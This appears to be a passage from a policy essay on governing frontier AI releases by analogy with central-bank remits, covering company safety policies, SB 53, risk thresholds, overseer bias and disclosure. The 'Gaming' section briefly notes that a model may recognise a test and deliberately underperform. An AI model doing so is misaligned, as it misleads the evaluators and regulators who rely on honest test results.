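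In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving the choice to a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly might represent the public's values better than a minister does. But voters could not remove it if they disliked the result, and Debelle and Fischer relied on voters having that power.

In Britain, a good first step would be to give the AI safety body a basis in statute. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that AI regulation needs independent institutions with statutory backing. Margetts, McBride and Mökander (2024), in *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, describe a recommendation to preserve the independence of the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. If Parliament had written the institute's purpose into law, ministers would have needed new legislation to change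 it in 2025.

A legislature could not give an AI body a target like 2% inflation because catastrophes are too rare for a target range for outcomes to work. A limit on estimated risk is more practical because the body can apply it before each release. The drawback is that an estimate is partly opinion, so argument can change it. The Bank of England cannot change the British inflation figure this way because the Office for National Statistics measures it.

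### Explaining a departure from the rules

AI companies already promise to explain some departures from their safety rules. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote only that its adoption of the protocols in its February 2025 framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

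Anthropic has gone furthest in rewriting its commitments. Its original 2023 policy included commitments to pause in some circumstances. According to Mehta, the February 2026 version replaced these commitments with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

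*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped devise such policies with the independent evaluator METR, says one of their original aims was to give companies a strong reason to build protections in time, by having them declare a more capable model unsafe to train without those protections. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

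Both assessments fit the theory of time inconsistency. A promise to pause is easy to make while the dangerous model is years away, but hard to keep once the model is nearly ready and competitors are close behind. The old commitment may therefore never have been fully believable, but dropping it could still harm people who had believed it.

The Governor must explain in an open letter why inflation is not 2% but cannot change the target to 4%, because the Chancellor sets it. A company that revises its own policy holds both roles, even if it publishes its changes and some of them tighten oversight. Anthropic revised its policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it publishes a dated log of the changes. In April, for example, it tightened oversight by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body discussed below, to request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve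 the reviewers.

California's SB 53 has put part of this duty into law. Since January, as Gadinis notes, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Under the EU code, developers are to log how and why each framework has changed and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's blueprint would write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into a federal framework.

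These are real duties to explain, and the fixed deadlines are stricter than anything in the Bank of England's remit. But the developer still writes most of the framework that it must then follow or justify changing. Minimum standards of the kind ARI wants would give the duty a firm benchmark.

### Forecasts, votes and overrides

A safety body could publish forecasts about failures that happen often enough to test the forecasts. For each model it approves, it might estimate the chance that the developer will need an emergency fix within 90 days. If it says 10% for each of 50 models, about five should need a fix. If ten or more do, the body has probably been too optimistic, since that would happen only about 2% of the time if the 10% estimates were right and the failures were independent.

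AI safety reporting is currently mostly descriptive. Developers publish a system card with each model, listing its abilities and known failures. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. He also reports that Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the past year. That is enough cases to show how good the reviewers' judgment is, if they record a forecast in each one and let an outsider check it later.

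To publish votes, the testing institutes would first have to create committees. Sunstein suggests five commissioners, partly because a group deliberates more. With each vote, a member could publish their estimate of a release's risk and the highest risk they would accept, much as a rate-setter's forecast can be separated from λ. Suppose two members vote against a model. One thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 1%, while the other thinks it is 0.2% and would accept 0.1%. Further testing may change the first member's mind, but the second disagrees with colleagues about values, which is a matter for whoever sets the goal.

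An open override is the easiest feature to copy because it requires no measurement. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 in June had the force of an override but was not open. Thomas would require the supervising agency to give reasons when it changes the private board's rules, to take public comments on its requests and to defend disputed changes in court. Mehta worries that a regulator could punish developers who fall out of political favour, and says its powers should expire unless the legislature renews them.

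Britain's Treasury can overrule the Bank of England first and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. The same order suits a government that wants to block an AI model, because a mistaken block usually delays a useful product by a few weeks. But a government that wants to release a model the safety body has refused should get legislators' approval first, because attackers could otherwise use the model or copy its published weights before the vote.

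### Protected terms and the OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

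The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Protected terms alone would not have settled this, because they normally allow dismissal for misconduct, which OpenAI alleges. Lisa Cook has kept her post at the Federal Reserve so far because she could challenge her dismissal in court. A neutral panel could have asked OpenAI which written rule the researchers broke and whether it had treated similar breaches the same way. It could also have asked the researchers what they told METR and why. Without such findings, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

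California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

The people who most need protection are those who can refuse a release. Giving every safety researcher a protected term would be excessive. The Bank of England's nine committee members have fixed terms, but its staff economists are ordinary employees. Thomas suggests that designated safety officers in each company be licensed by the industry body and report directly to that body's board. An officer could still lose their job, but they could take the licence to another company.

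Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to a protected board inside a company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five financially disinterested members who can select and remove some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. Reuters reported that Ben Bernanke became a trustee on 9 July 2026. According to Anthropic, he said that how AI's potential plays out would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

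Secure terms do not stop people from leaving, however. Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, has stepped down to join the company. Nothing suggests that this influenced his work as a trustee. But an overseer who may want a job at the company has some reason not to offend it, and protection against dismissal does not remove that reason. Mehta proposes a waiting period before regulators can join AI developers. A trust could apply the same rule to its trustees.

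### A remit for approving releases

These features can be put together in an invented example. A parliament creates a body that must approve each advanced model before release, and gives it limits on the estimated chance that the release will lead to a catastrophe within a year:

- At 0.1% or below, the body may approve the model freely.
- Above 1%, it may never approve the model.
- In between, it may approve the model if it publishes its reasons and a date, at most six months away, on which it will decide again.

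The two numbers follow from the earlier rule for blocking a model, which weighs the harm from a catastrophe against the loss of a useful product. Suppose parliament decides that a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as losing the least useful model, and 99 times as bad as losing the most useful. Their break-even risks, the highest at which they are worth releasing, are then 0.1% and 1%. Every model is worth approving below 0.1%, and none is above 1%. Between these limits, the right answer depends on how useful the particular model is. The body has discretion only in this range, because it can judge a model's usefulness and parliament cannot know it in advance.

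British safety regulators already divide risks in roughly this way. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive treated a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, and a risk of one in 10,000 as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. Between these levels, a firm must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. However, those limits concern individual deaths, and engineers have accident records for many industrial hazards.

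An AI body would find the estimate harder to make. If its figures could be wrong by a factor of three either way, a model with an estimated risk of 0.5% might have a true risk of 1.5%. The remit could therefore apply the 1% limit to the top of the body's range, which would bar any model with a central estimate above about 0.33%. The EU code similarly asks developers to include a safety margin.

The limits also need to cover more than one release at a time. If the body approves 20 models in a year, each with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2%. At 1% each, it is 18%. Parliament could add a yearly budget for total risk. When an agent makes several decisions, a joint budget works better than separate caps. The budget would still miss risks that the models share, such as Mehta's example of a jailbreak that works against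 several developers' systems before any of them can respond.

The dated review helps because a model's risk changes as people find new uses for it. According to a Council on Foreign Relations publication, a one-time certificate fails for systems that change between tests. But a review is useful only if the body can still withdraw the model, which it can't do once the developer has published the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights should therefore have to meet the 0.1% limit from the start.

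### If the body leans one way

The analysis so far assumes that the body shares parliament's goals. A body whose staff hope to work for AI companies may give too little weight to a catastrophe. One whose staff expect blame for disasters, but no credit for useful products, may refuse too many models. To see how the limits should account for these biases, suppose that the models' break-even risks are spread evenly between 0.1% and 1%, and that everyone can check the risk estimate.

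| How the body counts the cost of a catastrophe | Duty to approve up to | Ban on approval above |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true cost | None needed | 0.67% |
| The true cost | None needed | 1% |
| One and a half times the true cost | 0.2% | 1% (never reached) |
| Twice the true cost | 0.55% | 0.55% |

The developer-friendly body in the first row approves a model whenever the estimated risk is below twice the model's break-even risk. When the estimated risk is 0.67%, it approves every model with a break-even risk between 0.33% and 1%. The average break-even risk of those models is also 0.67%, so approving them does as much harm as good. At higher estimated risks, its approvals would do more harm than good, so parliament should lower the ceiling to 0.67%. For the same reason, the best cap in the earlier delegation example matched the average of the states in which it applied.

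If the body is cautious, changing the ceiling has no effect, because the body refuses risky models anyway. Permission to approve models freely below 0.1% doesn't help either, because the body might not use it. Parliament would have to raise the lower limit and require the body to approve any model below it. As the bias grows in either direction, the two limits converge on 0.55%, the average break-even risk, and the body loses all its discretion.

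The duty to explain should also depend on the body's bias. Suppose the body must explain its approvals, and this burden leads it to raise the minimum break-even risk it requires by 0.2 percentage points. At an estimated risk of 0.4%, the developer-friendly body would otherwise approve any model with a break-even risk above 0.2%. The burden raises that threshold to 0.4%, where parliament wants it. For an unbiased body, the same burden raises the threshold from 0.4% to 0.6%, so it refuses some models that are worth having. A cautious body should have to explain its refusals instead.

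Parliament may not know whether the body tends to be too strict or too lenient. Requiring it to give reasons for both approvals and refusals would be a sensible start, since a few years of published reasons might show which. A duty to approve models at a stated risk is harder to defend, because if parliament has underestimated the harm a catastrophe would do, the body would have to act on that mistake. I would limit the duty to risks so low that almost nobody disputes accepting them.

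### Gaming, lateness and secrecy

When a company's ability to sell its product depends on a number, the company has a reason to manipulate that number. Mehta's proposed measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do, for example, might be easy to manipulate. It multiplies the computing power used in training by scores between 0 and 1 for the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems. A model trained with one unit of computing power that scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach gets a result of 0.40. If the developer argues these scores down to 0.6 and 0.3, the result falls to 0.18.

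Banks have done the same with the internal models that determine how much capital they need. Regulators responded by setting a floor, so that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets cannot count for less than 72.5% of the result from a standard method. With the same floor, the developer's figure could not fall below 0.29. Mehta also wants developers to publish both figures, so that outsiders can see the gap. These measures limit gaming by companies but do little about the model itself, which may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Central banks do not face this problem, because the economy does not behave differently when statisticians measure it.

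Separating jobs would also help. Under the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, different organisations would define what counts as safe, build the testing tools and carry out the evaluations, with no industry money behind the definitions. In the hypothetical remit, the people who estimate the risk should not vote on approval. Developers could still game the estimate, but the body could refuse approval even if a developer got its estimate just below 1%.

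Another objection is that a letter of explanation after a catastrophe comes too late. This is correct and rules out copying the British trigger, which depends on inflation that has already happened. The Thai rule is a better model because it can require an explanation when the forecast leaves the target range. The invented remit goes further: it requires the explanation before release and adds a ceiling that no explanation can lift. It would still fail if the body badly underestimated a risk. Reports of smaller incidents could give some warning if a serious one brought the review forward.

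Explanations can also help attackers. A body that published exactly how a model had broken into a test system would be giving them instructions. The Council on Foreign Relations piece adds that an organisation with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Even a short notice that a release is delayed because of biological risks reveals something about what the model can do.

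Most of this is an argument for keeping details secret, which is compatible with a public record of decisions. *Who Can Say No?* recommends a register of decisions in which officials may classify an entry's contents but not its existence. Sunstein suggests classified and public versions of his commission's first report. SB 53 lets developers redact their safety documents to protect, for example, trade secrets or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

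The invented body could publish the estimated risk as a range, the votes, the kind of benefit that justified approval and the review date. A small group of legislators with security clearance could read the rest and report whether the public version was fair. Voters would have to trust that group, whereas they can look up the inflation rate themselves. But after the Fable 5 order, other developers would have learned a good deal from even a dated notice naming the responsible official and the conditions for lifting the restriction.
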